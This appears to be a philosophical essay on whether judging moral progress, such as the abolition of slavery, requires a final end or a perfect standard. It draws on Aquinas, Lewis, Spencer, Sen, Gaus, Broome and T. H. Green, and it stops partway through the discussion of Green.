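# Moral Progress Without a Final End: Whether It Can Be Explained and Ranked

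## What the question asks and which answers are possible

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, concepts, motives, practices or institutions. According to Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), the example philosophers cite most often is the abolition of chattel slavery in Britain and the United States in the nineteenth century. Few people now dispute that abolition was progress, though few would claim to know what a finished morality contains. Philosophers disagree about whether that ignorance matters. Some hold that anyone who calls abolition progress already assumes a goal towards which moral life moves, or a complete moral code that the later society fits better than the earlier one, even if nobody can state the goal or the code. Others hold that people can see that one state is better than another without assuming either.

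It was once common to believe that progress had a goal. Turgot and Condorcet, two writers of the French Enlightenment, expected science and political freedom to reinforce each other and improve human life over the long run. Hegel and Marx went further and argued that history was moving toward a final goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, world wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage made the idea of progress look naive in the twentieth century, and moral and political philosophers have partly revived it only in about the last decade. Most of them now defend the much more modest view that progress is possible but not guaranteed, happens in particular places, can be reversed, and has no fixed endpoint.

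### What a person who calls abolition progress must believe

To believe that moral progress has occurred is to believe that something changed and that something lasted through the change, since comparing two unrelated societies does not amount to claiming that either of them progressed. The philosopher Christoph Lumer adds that the new state must have a certain permanence, so a country that freed its slaves for a week and then recaptured them would not have progressed. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, also require a causal link between the earlier and the later state. In their example, nobody would say that an architect who alters a design at random and happens to improve it has made progress with the house.

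The later state must also be morally better than the earlier one. Godlovitch (1997), in *Morally We Roll Along*, notes that people today find selling a human being absurd as well as wrong, yet an eighteenth-century building in Charleston, South Carolina, once served as a slave auction centre. On his analysis, anyone who calls this change an improvement judges both periods by the same norms. This does not require people in both periods to accept those norms. Most Dutch people today would agree that their country has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but Musschenga and Meynen doubt that the sixteenth-century Dutch would. Judging progress requires a comparative standard, a criterion for ranking two states, and the people who lived in one of those states may well reject it.

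A person who calls abolition moral progress need not think that it was bound to happen, that nobody can undo it, or that nineteenth-century society improved in every other respect. She can also be unsure what else morality requires. The dispute is over whether she must believe in a goal or in some best state.

Abolition was a change in law and practice, and such changes don't always accompany changes in what people think. Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, describes progress in belief as a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, and progress in practice as the embodiment of that grasp in behaviour or institutions. Many people in Western societies, for example, have come to think that the interests of animals count, but most of them still eat the products of factory farms. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, is less willing to separate the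 two, because she thinks that beliefs and institutions change together. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, reports a distinction between "narrow" moral progress, which comes about through changed moral attitudes, and "wide" moral progress, which includes improvements that owe little to moral attitudes, such as lower child mortality. Abolition counts as narrow progress if moral conviction helped to bring it about, and how much it helped is disputed.

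Progress can also be global or local. Enlightenment thinkers tended to consider humanity as a whole. Recent authors mostly discuss local progress, though not all define it the same way. Musschenga and Meynen call progress local if it occurs in some parts of the world and not in others, and "partial" if it occurs in only one or a few domains of social life. Moody-Adams, whom they quote, calls progress local when it occurs within a limited domain of concern, and she holds that people can identify it there without first showing that beliefs and practices are all moving in a single direction. The judgement about abolition is local in both senses because it concerns certain countries and one institution.

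### Progress towards a goal and progress as improvement

Godlovitch separates two ideas that the word "progress" usually combines. Teleological progress is movement towards an end-state. A thing has progressed in this sense between an earlier time t1 and a later time t2 if it is closer to some stable goal G at t2 than it was at t1. Ameliorative progress, or improvement, means that the thing is better at t2 than at t1 by norms common to both times. We judge teleological progress by looking ahead to the goal and improvement by looking back to the earlier state.

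Progress towards a goal does not imply improvement, nor does improvement imply a goal. Every living thing progresses teleologically towards its death, but this does not make it better off. On Godlovitch's account, improvement without a goal is possible for two reasons. People's aims change over time, so no single goal need span the whole sequence, and there may be no end-state on which the changes converge, whatever anyone wants. Utopian doctrines, such as the expectation of a classless society at the close of history, combine the two ideas, since their adherents think both that the world is heading towards an end-state and that this state is better than the present one. Godlovitch also connects the ideas himself, arguing that separate improvements need some overarching point and that morality is the best candidate for providing it.

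A teleological process need not finish. Musschenga and Meynen observe that people may approach a goal without ever reaching it, and they compare this to an athlete who keeps improving although there is no perfect performance. But the comparison seems to illustrate improvement without a goal rather than progress toward an unreachable one. If there is no perfect performance, the athlete is not getting nearer to it. She is getting faster, which is improvement in Godlovitch's ameliorative sense.

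The simplest account of moral progress as improvement is what Jamieson (2002), in *Is There Progress in Morality?*, called the "naive conception". As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than the one before it, or when right acts become more prevalent. (Musschenga and Meynen accept the first half as a definition but treat the second as a criterion, a sign by which people might recognise progress.) This account gives no standard for "better" or "right", so it can't be used to judge a change until someone supplies one. That would be easy with a single fixed principle, such as impartial benevolence, or a stable set of virtues. But few philosophers now think that any one moral theory is enough to measure the state of a society, and modern societies contain many conflicting values. The encyclopedia entry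 concludes that this pluralism rules out the naive conception.

That conclusion looks too strong. Jamieson points out in a note to his paper that the naive conception does not require a complete ranking of all states of affairs. A partial ordering, which ranks some pairs consistently and leaves others unranked, can be enough. If A is better than B, the move from B to A can be progress even if we do not know how C compares with either. Plural values do make some pairs hard to rank. For example, a society may gain individual freedom and lose solidarity, and there may be no way to weigh the gain against the loss. But it does not follow that a country with slavery is also hard to rank against the same country without it.

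Jamieson himself gives two cases in which "later and better" is not sufficient. In the first, one state of affairs brings about another with all the same people, each just as happy as before, plus one additional, slightly happy person. He denies that this is moral progress, since people cannot simply breed their way to it. In the second, the world is getting very bad very fast but improves slightly at one point, and without this improvement it could not have become so bad so fast. He doubts that anyone would call the improvement progress. So the naive conception needs a standard from elsewhere and some condition on how the improvement comes about and what it leads to.

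### Final end and completed morality

Philosophers who say that moral progress requires something complete may mean either a final end or a completed morality. A final end is a single goal for the sake of which people should do everything else, and reaching it would complete moral development. A completed morality is a full account of what morality requires, which nobody would have to add to or revise.

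A completed morality and a final end could each exist without the other. Suppose that morality consists entirely of exceptionless rules, such as "keep your promises", "do not kill the innocent" and "own no one". A full list of such rules would be a completed morality, even if the rules served no goal. People who went from obeying half of them to obeying all of them would behave better without advancing any further purpose. Jamieson rejects pure rule theories like this as implausible, but they are coherent. Now suppose instead that the final end is a world in which every human being flourishes. Someone could know this and still lack most of the account of morality, such as who owes what to whom, or what to do when one person's flourishing conflicts with another's. If new circumstances kept raising such questions, the account might never be complete, even though the end stayed the same.

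A completed morality, meaning a complete and permanent set of valid norms, might exist without anyone alive having it. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2018) argue that nobody should measure moral progress by a fixed list of the norms that people now think valid, because people have often been wrong about morality and there is no reason to think that the sources of their errors have gone away. Any account of moral progress is therefore provisional, the best that people can do for now. Buchanan and Powell add that this holds even if there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, as moral realists believe.

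If moral progress consists in coming to know moral truths, then its goal would be for people to know all of them, and reaching that goal would include having the completed morality. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies present-day moral realists under teleology. The label can mislead, because such a realist believes in a fixed standard but need not believe in one overriding purpose or in a history that runs towards it.

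### Three questions and four answers

"Does moral progress need a final end?" combines several questions: whether a final end exists, whether anyone can describe it, and whether anyone needs it to rank two states or to explain how one came out of the other.

A person can answer each of these without settling the rest. A religious believer may think that God has set humanity a final end, and also that no one needs theology to see that a town with a slave market is worse than the same town without it. Someone else may be sure that there is an end but unable to say what it is; Albersmeier allows for an end-state that moral agents do not yet understand and may never understand. She also thinks that people can talk meaningfully about moral progress without deciding whether such a state exists. Godlovitch describes a further attitude, which he calls weak teleology, in which people treat a process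 as if it had an end-state, without knowing that it has one, because this helps them explain and predict. He thinks that nobody is entitled to claim more than this in large fields such as science and morality.

Ranking moral changes and explaining them also require different things. An end could serve as a measure, so that people judge a change by how much closer it brings them to that end. It could also serve as a cause that draws events toward it. Hegel's end was both a measure and a cause. For present-day realists, moral truths are only a measure, and progress depends on human beings discovering them and acting on them.

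The argument that there is no moral progress because there is no final end needs a further premise, that nobody can rank two states without such an end. People who conflate the questions leave this premise out, but most of the disagreement is about it. Four answers are possible.

One possible answer is that moral progress has a final end and philosophers can say what it is. Hegel held that world history is the process by which Spirit, the rational principle he found at work in events, realises its essence, which is freedom. He traced this process through four stages and believed it had reached completion in the constitutional monarchy of his own Prussia.

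One possible answer is that moral progress has a final end, but nobody can yet describe it. Thomas Hill Green, a nineteenth-century British idealist, held that moral life moves towards a full realisation of human capacities, and that nobody can say in detail what this would be before reaching it.

One possible answer is that there is no final end but people can still rank states. The pragmatist Philip Kitcher speaks of "progress from" rather than "progress to". On his view, people make pragmatic progress by overcoming the problems of their current state, and this progress has no endpoint. Many moral realists could agree with him that there is no final end, though they would agree with him on little else.

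One possible answer is that there is no final end, only change. Jesse Prinz, a moral relativist, says that a society that replaces one set of values with another has undergone a "moral conversion", and he denies that the new set is morally better. He allows for gains in things such as consistency, stability and well-being, but counts these as non-moral improvements.

Kant is harder to place. He wrote that one can regard human history as the completion of a hidden plan of nature, leading to a perfect political constitution, which sounds like an end that exists and that philosophers can describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the reading of this plan as a regulative principle, although others dispute it. On that reading, people should think as if nature had such a plan, because hope and responsible action depend on doing so, but history itself remains open. The need for an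 end is then practical. A person may need the thought of an end to keep working for a better state, but whether she needs it to judge that the abolition of slavery was an improvement is a separate question.

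## Whether "better" presupposes "best"

It is tempting to think that anyone who calls one thing better than another relies on a perfect case, whether or not she has ever thought about one. The argument has three premises:

1. Some moral codes and some states of society are better than others.
2. To call one of them better than another is to say that it comes closer to a perfect case.
3. Nothing can come closer to a perfect case unless there is one.

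It follows that there is a perfect case. Relativists such as Prinz reject premise 1, but most other people accept it, and premise 3 seems uncontroversial. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, and Thomas Aquinas, Herbert Spencer and C. S. Lewis each defended some version of it.

### Aquinas, Spencer and Lewis

Aquinas's version is the Fourth Way, the fourth of his five arguments for the existence of God. In *Summa Theologica*, he observes that some things are more good, true or noble than others. He claims that things have more of such a quality the more closely they resemble whatever has most of it, as hotter things more closely resemble what is hottest. The encyclopedia article *Degrees of Perfection, Argument for the Existence of God* uses another translation of this claim, in which comparative terms "describe varying degrees of approximation to a superlative". Aquinas concludes that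 something must be truest, best and noblest. To get from there to God, he needs a further premise, which the Thomistic Institute's *Can One Statement Be More True Than Another?* quotes. He says that the maximum in any kind causes everything else of that kind, as fire, which he took to be the hottest thing, causes the heat in all hot things. So whatever is best causes the goodness of everything else.

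Spencer, a Victorian philosopher who tried to base ethics on the theory of evolution, thought that judging conduct required the idea of a perfect society rather than a perfect being. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he distinguished absolute from relative ethics. Absolute ethics describes how people would act in an ideal society, which he expected evolution to bring about. Relative ethics identifies the least wrong option for people in existing societies. Spencer thought that relative ethics depends on absolute ethics, and he compared this to mechanics. A physicist first works out how a lever would behave if it were rigid and frictionless, and then corrects for the bending and friction of real levers. Moralists should likewise begin with what is right among fully adapted people and then allow for the defects of actual ones. In an earlier book, *Social Statics*, Spencer had gone further and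 claimed that a moral problem involving a "crooked man" has no solution.

In BBC radio talks during the Second World War, and later in *Mere Christianity*, Lewis (1952) argued that it would make no sense to prefer Christian morality to Nazi morality if no set of moral ideas were better than any other. Anyone who calls one set better, he said, measures both by a standard that must be different from either. He called this standard Real Morality and thought that it held whatever people believed about it. He compared moral ideas to two people's ideas of New York, one of which can be truer than the other only because New York is a real place. In a passage on the website Afterall, Lewis also argued that a permanent moral standard is compatible with progress and necessary for it.

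Even if all three arguments worked, they would establish different things. Spencer's ideal society could serve as a final end. Lewis's Real Morality is more like a completed morality. Aquinas's maximum is God, and he argued separately that human life has a final end.

### What a standard has to be

Lewis is right that a comparison needs a standard distinct from the two things compared, but it doesn't follow that the standard is a perfect case. A carpenter can find out which of two planks is longer by laying a ruler against both. The ruler is not the longest possible plank, and it would work equally well if planks had no maximum length.

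The same is true of heat, Aquinas's own example. People ranked temperatures with thermometers for more than a century before Lord Kelvin proposed an absolute scale in 1848. The lowest point on that scale is absolute zero, which physicists can approach but not reach. People could tell that one winter was colder than another without knowing about absolute zero, and they can tell which of two ovens is hotter without knowing whether there is a highest temperature.

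Political philosophers have drawn the same distinction. David Wiens, in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, defines an evaluative criterion as a basic value people look for when judging possible societies, such as personal liberty. Such a criterion specifies what to compare, but it does not describe the society with the most liberty, and there may not be one.

Premise 2 is true of some comparatives, though. One forgery is better than another if it looks more like the original, and a person who had never seen the original wouldn't know how to rank them. "Straighter" and "more nearly full" also refer to a perfect case. But since other comparatives don't, a philosopher can't show that moral "better" refers to a perfect case just by pointing out that it is a comparative. She needs to argue that moral goodness is more like straightness than like length.

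A defender of Aquinas could reply that heat was only an illustration, and that finite things have goodness, unlike heat or length, only by sharing in a source that is good by its own nature. This may be true, but it is a theory about where goodness comes from. Someone who says that abolition made a country better has not said anything about that, so the theory needs support from elsewhere.

Spencer's comparison has a different weakness, which is that the ideal lever is useful to an engineer because she also knows, from studying real ones, how much they bend and rub. She can find out which of two bearings has less friction by measuring both. In ethics the ideal case may also offer no guidance on the problem people face. In a society where nobody has ever owned slaves, no question arises about how to treat a fugitive or what a freed person is owed, so absolute ethics contains no answers for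 relative ethics to adjust. Spencer could still make the much weaker claim that thinking about ideal conditions helps people notice which features of a society matter, but that would not show that relative ethics depends on absolute ethics.

### Rankings with gaps

A standard can also give a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose people score societies from 0 to 10 on freedom and on solidarity. Society A scores 3 on freedom and 4 on solidarity, B scores 4 and 6, and C scores 6 and 3. People have no agreed way to trade freedom against solidarity, so they adopt the cautious rule that one society is better than another if it scores at least as high on both criteria and higher on at least one.

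| Comparison | Freedom | Solidarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with A | 4 against 3 | 6 against 4 | B is better |
| C with A | 6 against 3 | 3 against 4 | unranked |
| C with B | 6 against 4 | 3 against 6 | unranked |

So a move from A to B is an improvement, however people eventually decide to compare C with either.

"Unranked" does not mean "equally good". Suppose C gains a little freedom and becomes C+, with scores of (7, 3). C+ is better than C. If C and A were equally good, C+ would also be better than A. But A still has more solidarity than C+, so the rule leaves them unranked.

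Economists call an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. B and C are both maximal, but neither is optimal, so the set A, B and C has no best state. Moving from A to B is still a clear improvement. This shows that a ranking does not need a best member.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks that judgements about justice are often like this. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen asks whether even these people would arrive at a single set of principles. In his best-known example, three children quarrel over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, another is so poor that she has no other toys, and the third made it. Each has a serious claim, and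 impartiality alone may not settle who should get it. Kamm (2011), in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, summarises Sen's view: people can answer some questions about comparative justice without being able to answer all of them, and can weigh several factors even though these have no common measure.

Adding a perfect case to this example does not fill the gap in the ranking. An ideal society that scores (10, 10) is better than A, B and C, but B and C are still unranked. A critic may object that a partial ordering fails exactly where people need help, since they rarely argue about cases like A and B. The critic has a point, but the objection doesn't support the need for a perfect case here, because the perfect case leaves the same gap.

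Ranking B and C by how far they fall short of the ideal requires deciding how much each criterion counts. B falls short by 6 points of freedom and 4 of solidarity, 10 in all, while C falls short by 4 and 7, or 11 in all. B is therefore closer if the criteria count equally. But if freedom counts double, B falls short by 16 and C by 15, so C is closer. Once the weights are set, the ideal is no longer needed, because adding up the scores directly gives the same ranking. With equal weights, B has 10 points and C has 9. With freedom counted double, B has 14 and C has 15.

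This works because more freedom and more solidarity are always better in the example. Some moral criteria have a right amount instead. A punishment can be too harsh or too lenient, and one sentence is better than another if it is closer to what the offender deserves. Here premise 2 looks correct, but people can still make many of these comparisons without knowing the right amount. Someone who is sure that a petty thief deserves no more than a year in prison can conclude that one year is better than ten, without knowing whether the right sentence is six months, a week or a fine.

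### Three histories of improvement

Even if every pair of states had a ranking, there might be no best state. We can imagine three histories in which each generation does better than the last, at least for a while.

In one country the share of people who are legally free rises from 70 per cent to 80, then 90, then the maximum of 100, where it stays.

In another country, each generation's courts are better than the last. The share of correct verdicts in generation n is 1 − 1/n, which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. This share approaches a limit of 1 but never reaches it, so no generation's courts are the best.

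In another country, people keep finding new worthwhile things to do with their lives, and successive generations score 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. No generation is best, and the scores have no upper limit.

In all of these countries the third generation is better than the second, and people can tell this from the two scores without knowing how the series continues. Whether there is a best state is a separate fact about the whole series, which people may discover later or never.

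The courts also show that premise 3 is more questionable than it looked, since their record comes closer and closer to perfection although no perfect court ever exists. The number 1 exists, and so does the idea of a court that makes no mistakes, but Aquinas needed a real being and Spencer needed a society that would one day exist.

"Closer to perfection" also implies more than "better" does. Suppose we replace each score n in the series 1, 2, 3 and so on with 1 − 1/n. The new scores are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on, in the same order. So if the scores record only which generation is better than which, the endless rise and the approach to a limit describe the same history. To tell them apart, we would have to know how much better each generation is than the last. Premise 2 therefore gives "better" more meaning than it has. A person can be sure that each of several reforms improved her country without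 having an opinion on whether the improvements are getting smaller.

Human beings will only ever build finitely many societies. If all of them can be ranked against one another, with ties allowed, at least one will be as good as or better than every other. It would be the best of those societies without having to be perfect. Similarly, the tallest of three children does not have a perfect height, and we find out which child is tallest by comparing them with each other.

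### Broome on goodness and betterness

If people find the best by comparing, "better" may be a more basic notion than "best". In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, Broome (1993) argues that anyone who knew, for every pair of alternatives, which was better, if either, would know everything there is to know about goodness. He treats it as a fact of logic that betterness is transitive, so that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z. But he does not think that betterness needs an absolute scale.

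Statements that something is good look like a problem for this view because they don't mention a comparison. Broome answers that they usually imply one. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. Similarly, "abolition was a good thing" can mean that abolition was better than the continued slavery that would otherwise have followed, which involves no reference to a perfect society.

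Not every property works like this, and Broome considers whether goodness is an exception. The claim that an electron has no width means more than that nothing is narrower, because zero width is a definite amount. If goodness had a natural zero like this, it would not reduce to betterness. The most promising candidate is the point at which a life is just worth living, but Broome argues that this too depends on a comparison. Asking whether a life is good may mean asking whether it is better for the person to go on living than to die now, or whether it is better that the life takes place than that it doesn't. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, makes the related point that people choosing among available options could, for that practical purpose, do without any line between just and unjust, as long as they could order the options from less just to more.

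Broome looks for an absolute zero of goodness because he thinks that if goodness had absolute degrees of any sort, it would surely have a zero. This leaves a gap in his argument, because he doesn't argue against an absolute maximum, and he says himself that some properties have one. For example, a calculation can be perfectly correct, which means more than that no other calculation is more correct.

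Lewis could use this point. His New York example is about the truth of ideas, and truth does seem to behave like correctness. If moral progress means that people's moral beliefs become more accurate, then there must be something for them to be accurate about, and a belief that gets it entirely right cannot become more accurate. A moral realist might accept this about moral beliefs, and she would be right to.

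But a perfectly true morality need not describe a perfect state. A complete and correct account of the whole numbers includes the facts that five is greater than three and that every whole number has a greater one, but no greatest number exists. A correct morality could likewise consist of truths about which states are better than others, with no state that is best. We also don't need to know the whole of the true morality to compare two people's beliefs about slavery. If owning people is wrong, then a person who believes this is right and a person who denies it is mistaken, whatever the truth about promises or animals.

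### Sen's mountains, paintings and wine

Sen argued in a 2006 article that political philosophers don't need a theory of perfect justice to compare societies, and developed the argument in his book *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He criticises what he calls transcendental theory, which tries to identify the perfectly just society instead of comparing the societies that people could actually have. According to the political theorist Valentini, Sen considers Rawls's theory transcendental because it delivers a unique set of principles, the principles select institutions and don't apply to individual behaviour, and a society whose institutions satisfy them is perfectly just. Sen holds that for choosing policies or institutions, knowledge of the perfectly just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient". The essay *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) calls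 this the Redundancy Claim.

Sen uses mountains to show that comparing two options does not require knowing the best one. Everest is the highest mountain in the world, but that fact is no use to a person who wants to know whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Reformers also seem to manage without a theory of perfect justice. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, which shares its title with the book, Sen (2008) gives the example of the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, who spent his life fighting poverty and never theorised about justice.

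Sen uses paintings and wine to show that knowing the best option is not sufficient for ranking the others. Being certain that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world does not tell someone whether to choose a Picasso or a Dalí. She might choose whichever is more like the *Mona Lisa*, but likeness is a poor guide to value. A person who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

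Societies can be like the wine. A perfectly just world would have no naval patrols to intercept slave ships, because there would be no slave ships. A country that scrapped its patrols while the trade continued would become worse, even though it would be more like that world in one respect.

Defenders of Rawls can agree that everyone recognised the injustice of slavery without first describing a perfect society, and still hold that slavery is unjust because of its distance from a just society. The ideal would then explain the ranking, even though nobody needs it to rank societies. But the patrols example shows that this distance has to depend on the features that matter, weighted by how much they matter, rather than on overall unlikeness. Someone who knows which features matter, and how much, can usually rank the two states directly, as with societies B and C.

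She does need the standard, though, and she may find it in a theory of justice. Rawls held that economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. That principle helps to describe his perfectly just society, but people can also use it to compare two unjust societies by asking which one's worst-off members fare better. *Sen's Modest Justice* separates theories of ideal social arrangements from theories of values for this reason. Sen's argument against needing an ideal arrangement gives no reason to stop theorising about values.

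### The reformer on a local peak

The most serious objection to Sen concerns sequences of reforms. The Niskanen Center's *How political idealism leads us astray* (2016) sums up his advice to reformers as "just go up", because a climber doesn't need to know what the summit looks like as long as each step takes her higher. But this rule only takes her to the top of the mountain she is already on, which may not be the highest.

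A. John Simmons, a defender of Rawls, argues in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that the greater justice of one imperfect society over another settles which to pursue only if both lie on equally feasible routes to perfect justice. A reform that removes an injustice today may make a fully just society harder to reach later, and reformers can't tell whether it will unless they know what a fully just society is.

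Suppose a society has five possible arrangements, placed in a row, and each reform moves it to a neighbouring one. The arrangements score 5, 7, 4, 6 and 10 for justice. A reformer starts at 5 and accepts only gains. She moves to 7 and stops, because the next arrangement scores 4. She has reached a local peak, an arrangement better than its neighbours but not the best in the row. To reach 10 she would have to go through 4 and 6, but her rule doesn't allow the drop from 7 to 4.

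The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that real societies face this problem because their institutions affect one another. Gaus (2018), restating the argument of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, describes a society that makes decisions about public goods, private goods, incomes and employment. It can leave each to markets, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible arrangements. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets handle the rest. One person's ideal is to keep the market for private goods and decide everything else by vote. She scores the present arrangement at 50 and her ideal at 100.

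Putting public goods to a vote, an obvious first step, makes the society more like the ideal. But while markets still determine incomes, the rich may control the voting, and justice may fall to 40. If the society instead lets the bureaucracy set incomes, it becomes less like the ideal, yet justice may rise to 60. A reformer therefore has to choose between making the society more just now and moving it towards the ideal. Gaus calls this "The Choice". The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes him as saying that the improvements a society gives up to pursue the ideal may be large and relatively certain.

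Gaus took the mathematics from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's model of genes. N is the number of parts in a system, and K is the number of other parts that each part's contribution depends on. If K is 0, the total is the sum of the separate contributions, so a reformer who improves one part at a time will reach the highest total. If K is N − 1, every part affects every other, so changing one part can change the total unpredictably, and local peaks become common. Gaus argues that as N and K grow, The Choice becomes almost certain to arise. How far actual institutions depend on one another is an empirical matter, but his example of wealth and voting is plausible enough to show that K is not 0.

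This need not bring back the final end. Before it made sense to leave, the reformer at 7 would have to know that some other arrangement scores 10, that a route leads there through 4 and 6, and that the gain is worth the losses on the way, but not that 10 is the highest score possible. Suppose the row continues 8, 12, 9, 15 and so on, with each peak higher than the last and no highest peak. The reformer who accepts only gains still gets stuck at 7, and 10 is still better than 7. So the problem of local peaks can arise where there is no best state, and a comparison with a distant state solves it.

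Knowing that 10 is the best would not be enough either. Suppose that each arrangement lasts a decade before the society can move again, and that the scores are amounts people can add up. After three decades, staying at 7 has yielded 21, while the journey has yielded 4 + 6 + 10 = 20. The journey is ahead after four decades, by 30 to 28, but some of the people who bore the losses may not live that long. The society might also get stuck on the way. If it ends up at either 10 or 4, and we ignore the time in between, leaving 7 raises what Estlund calls "expected justice" only if the chance of success is better than one half. These calculations are the same whether 10 is the best possible arrangement or merely a better one than 7.

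Simmons is right, then, that a reformer should not look only at the next step. Suppose a government in a slave society proposes to limit working hours and floggings. An abolitionist might oppose the measure because she fears that milder slavery would last longer. To do so sensibly, she has to compare regulated slavery with a society several steps away that has no slavery, and judge which policy is more likely to lead there. But she can do this without any view about perfect justice. Simmons's stronger claim, that comparing lower peaks matters conclusively only in relation to the highest, is hard to accept if the highest is out of reach, because the difference between a height of 5 and a height of 7 still matters to the people who live there.

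Gaus himself did not conclude that reformers should follow an ideal. All the evidence about how societies work comes from societies that have existed, so the less an arrangement resembles any of them, the less anyone knows about how just it would be. The ideal is often the least familiar arrangement. Gaus expected that a society nearing its ideal would almost certainly re-evaluate it drastically. The Niskanen Center's essay gives revolutionary communism as a warning, because its leaders fought reforms they knew would help workers, for the sake of a socialist society that never appeared.

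This uncertainty affects every distant state, including those that nobody regards as ideal, so it also weakens the case for leaving 7 in search of 10. How much depends on the evidence, which can be good even for a distant state, because an arrangement that is several reforms away for one society may already exist in another. Americans in the 1850s who wanted to know whether a society could manage without slavery could look at the northern states.

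## Green's absolute end that cannot be described, and Dewey's criticism

A set of states can be ranked without having a best member. But Green had a different reason for believing in a final end. In *Prolegomena to Ethics*, he began with what happens when a person wants something and concluded that people make moral progress only because they have the idea of an absolute good. Green, who taught philosophy at Oxford, had almost finished the book when he died in 1882, and A. C. Bradley published it the next year. The American philosopher John Dewey, later a leading pragmatist, thought Green's theory was the best modern one of its kind, but he argued in *Green's Theory of the Moral Motive* (1892) that nobody could use its central idea.

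### From a want to an absolute good

An animal that needs food has an impulse to eat and acts on it. A human being can also notice that she is hungry. Green thinks that she then distinguishes herself from her hunger and can think of a future state in which she has eaten. The idea of herself in that state moves her to eat. Green's example is Esau, who sells his birthright for a meal in the Book of Genesis. Esau would not have had this motive without his hunger, but the motive itself was the idea of finding his own good in eating. Green says that if hunger alone had moved him, Esau would not have held himself responsible for the sale.

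A person has many wants and is not identical with any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* quotes Green's description of a man who feels at once an impulse to avenge an insult, a bodily want, a call of duty and a fear of the consequences. Until he decides, all four are in a way external to him. He wills something only when he identifies himself with one of them and takes its object as his good for the time being. If he can stand back from each want, he can also ask what would satisfy *him*, as opposed to his anger or his hunger. Green calls this a satisfaction on the whole and, in a passage that Dewey quotes, describes it as "an idea never realizable, but forever striving to realize itself".

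Things like a meal or revenge don't satisfy a person on the whole, so whatever she gets, she can still think of a better state of herself. According to Green, moral progress comes from this ability. People with even a vague idea of an absolute good can find their present way of life inadequate and try to change it.

So far the argument shows at most that people can always think of something better, which does not require a best state.

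Green fills this gap by claiming that anyone who speaks of human development presupposes certain capacities and a state that would really fulfil them, so development can't go on to infinity. He also thinks that an eternal mind already contains these capacities, fully realised. He argued for this mind's existence in the first part of the book, on the ground that objective knowledge is possible only if all facts are already related to one another in a single consciousness. In his view, individual minds are parts or limited reproductions of this eternal mind.

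The claim about development is true of an acorn, which grows into an oak. If moral history develops in the same way, it has an end-state by definition. But an improvement such as the abolition of slavery need not be a stage in the growth of anything, and Green's main reason for thinking it is one is his belief in an eternal mind.

### What can be said about the end

Green had a good reason not to describe the absolute end. People find out what they are capable of by doing it, so describing every human capacity fully developed would require experience that nobody has had. Before the invention of writing, for example, nobody could have described the life of a novelist. Green accepted that "we can only speak or think in negatives" about a completely developed life.

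Green does rule out some accounts of the end. It can't be a state in which persons have disappeared or serve merely as means. He therefore rejects the idea that individuals might exist for the sake of a nation's greatness or the progress of Humanity, unless the progress of Humanity means the progress of actual persons. The end also can't be the greatest sum of pleasures. He argues that nobody ever enjoys a sum of pleasures, because pleasures come one after another, and that each new one brings a person no nearer to a lasting good.

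Green's positive statements are less helpful. He says that the unconditional good is the good will, and that the good will is the will for the unconditional good. He admits that this is circular but thinks the circle is unavoidable. If a person develops by trying to live up to an ideal of her own perfection, then a good will is both her aim and her means of reaching it. He says that hedonists avoid the circle only because their ideal is not a moral one.

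### Guidance from the past

Green thinks that a person who can't describe the end can instead get guidance from the progress people have already made. Earlier generations built institutions and worked out codes of duty in trying to live better, and she can learn what human capacities are by reflecting on these. Even someone with a very thin idea of perfection can therefore remain, as Green puts it, "loyal in the spirit to established morality, industrious in some work of recognized utility".

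The words "in the spirit" matter because Green was not telling people to conform. He thought conventional morality arose because people compared their conduct with an ideal, and that nobody will fully understand it without doing the same. A conscientious person compares her own motives with an ideal of goodness, and a reformer compares her society with a better one. Making the comparison gives each of them a reason to find out what to do, though it doesn't show them exactly what that is.

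In his theory of knowledge, Green gives an example that may help explain how an idea could guide people before they can say what it contains. A reader assumes from the start that a sentence has a meaning, and this assumption guides her as she works out what it means. Perhaps people likewise assume that there is an absolute good and gradually discover what it is. But the reader is right to assume a meaning because somebody wrote the sentence. Green thought that there was a mind behind history too. Without that belief, the example shows only that a vague assumption can be useful, which it could be even if it were false.

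### How the common good widens

Green's best evidence for his view is that people have come to seek the good of a larger and larger group. He thinks this began with the family. Even in the earliest societies, he says, a man could not imagine himself in a better state without imagining others sharing it with him. Someone who can look ahead also wants a good that will last, and his family's welfare will outlast him.

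According to Green, the Greeks were the first to form a definite idea of a society of free people under law, "each his own master yet each his brother's keeper". But they applied it only to select groups living among aliens and slaves. Stoic philosophers, Roman jurists and Christian teachers helped extend it, until the best people recognised duties to every human being. Green thinks the same reason was at work throughout, because nothing in the idea of a common good justified the exclusions.

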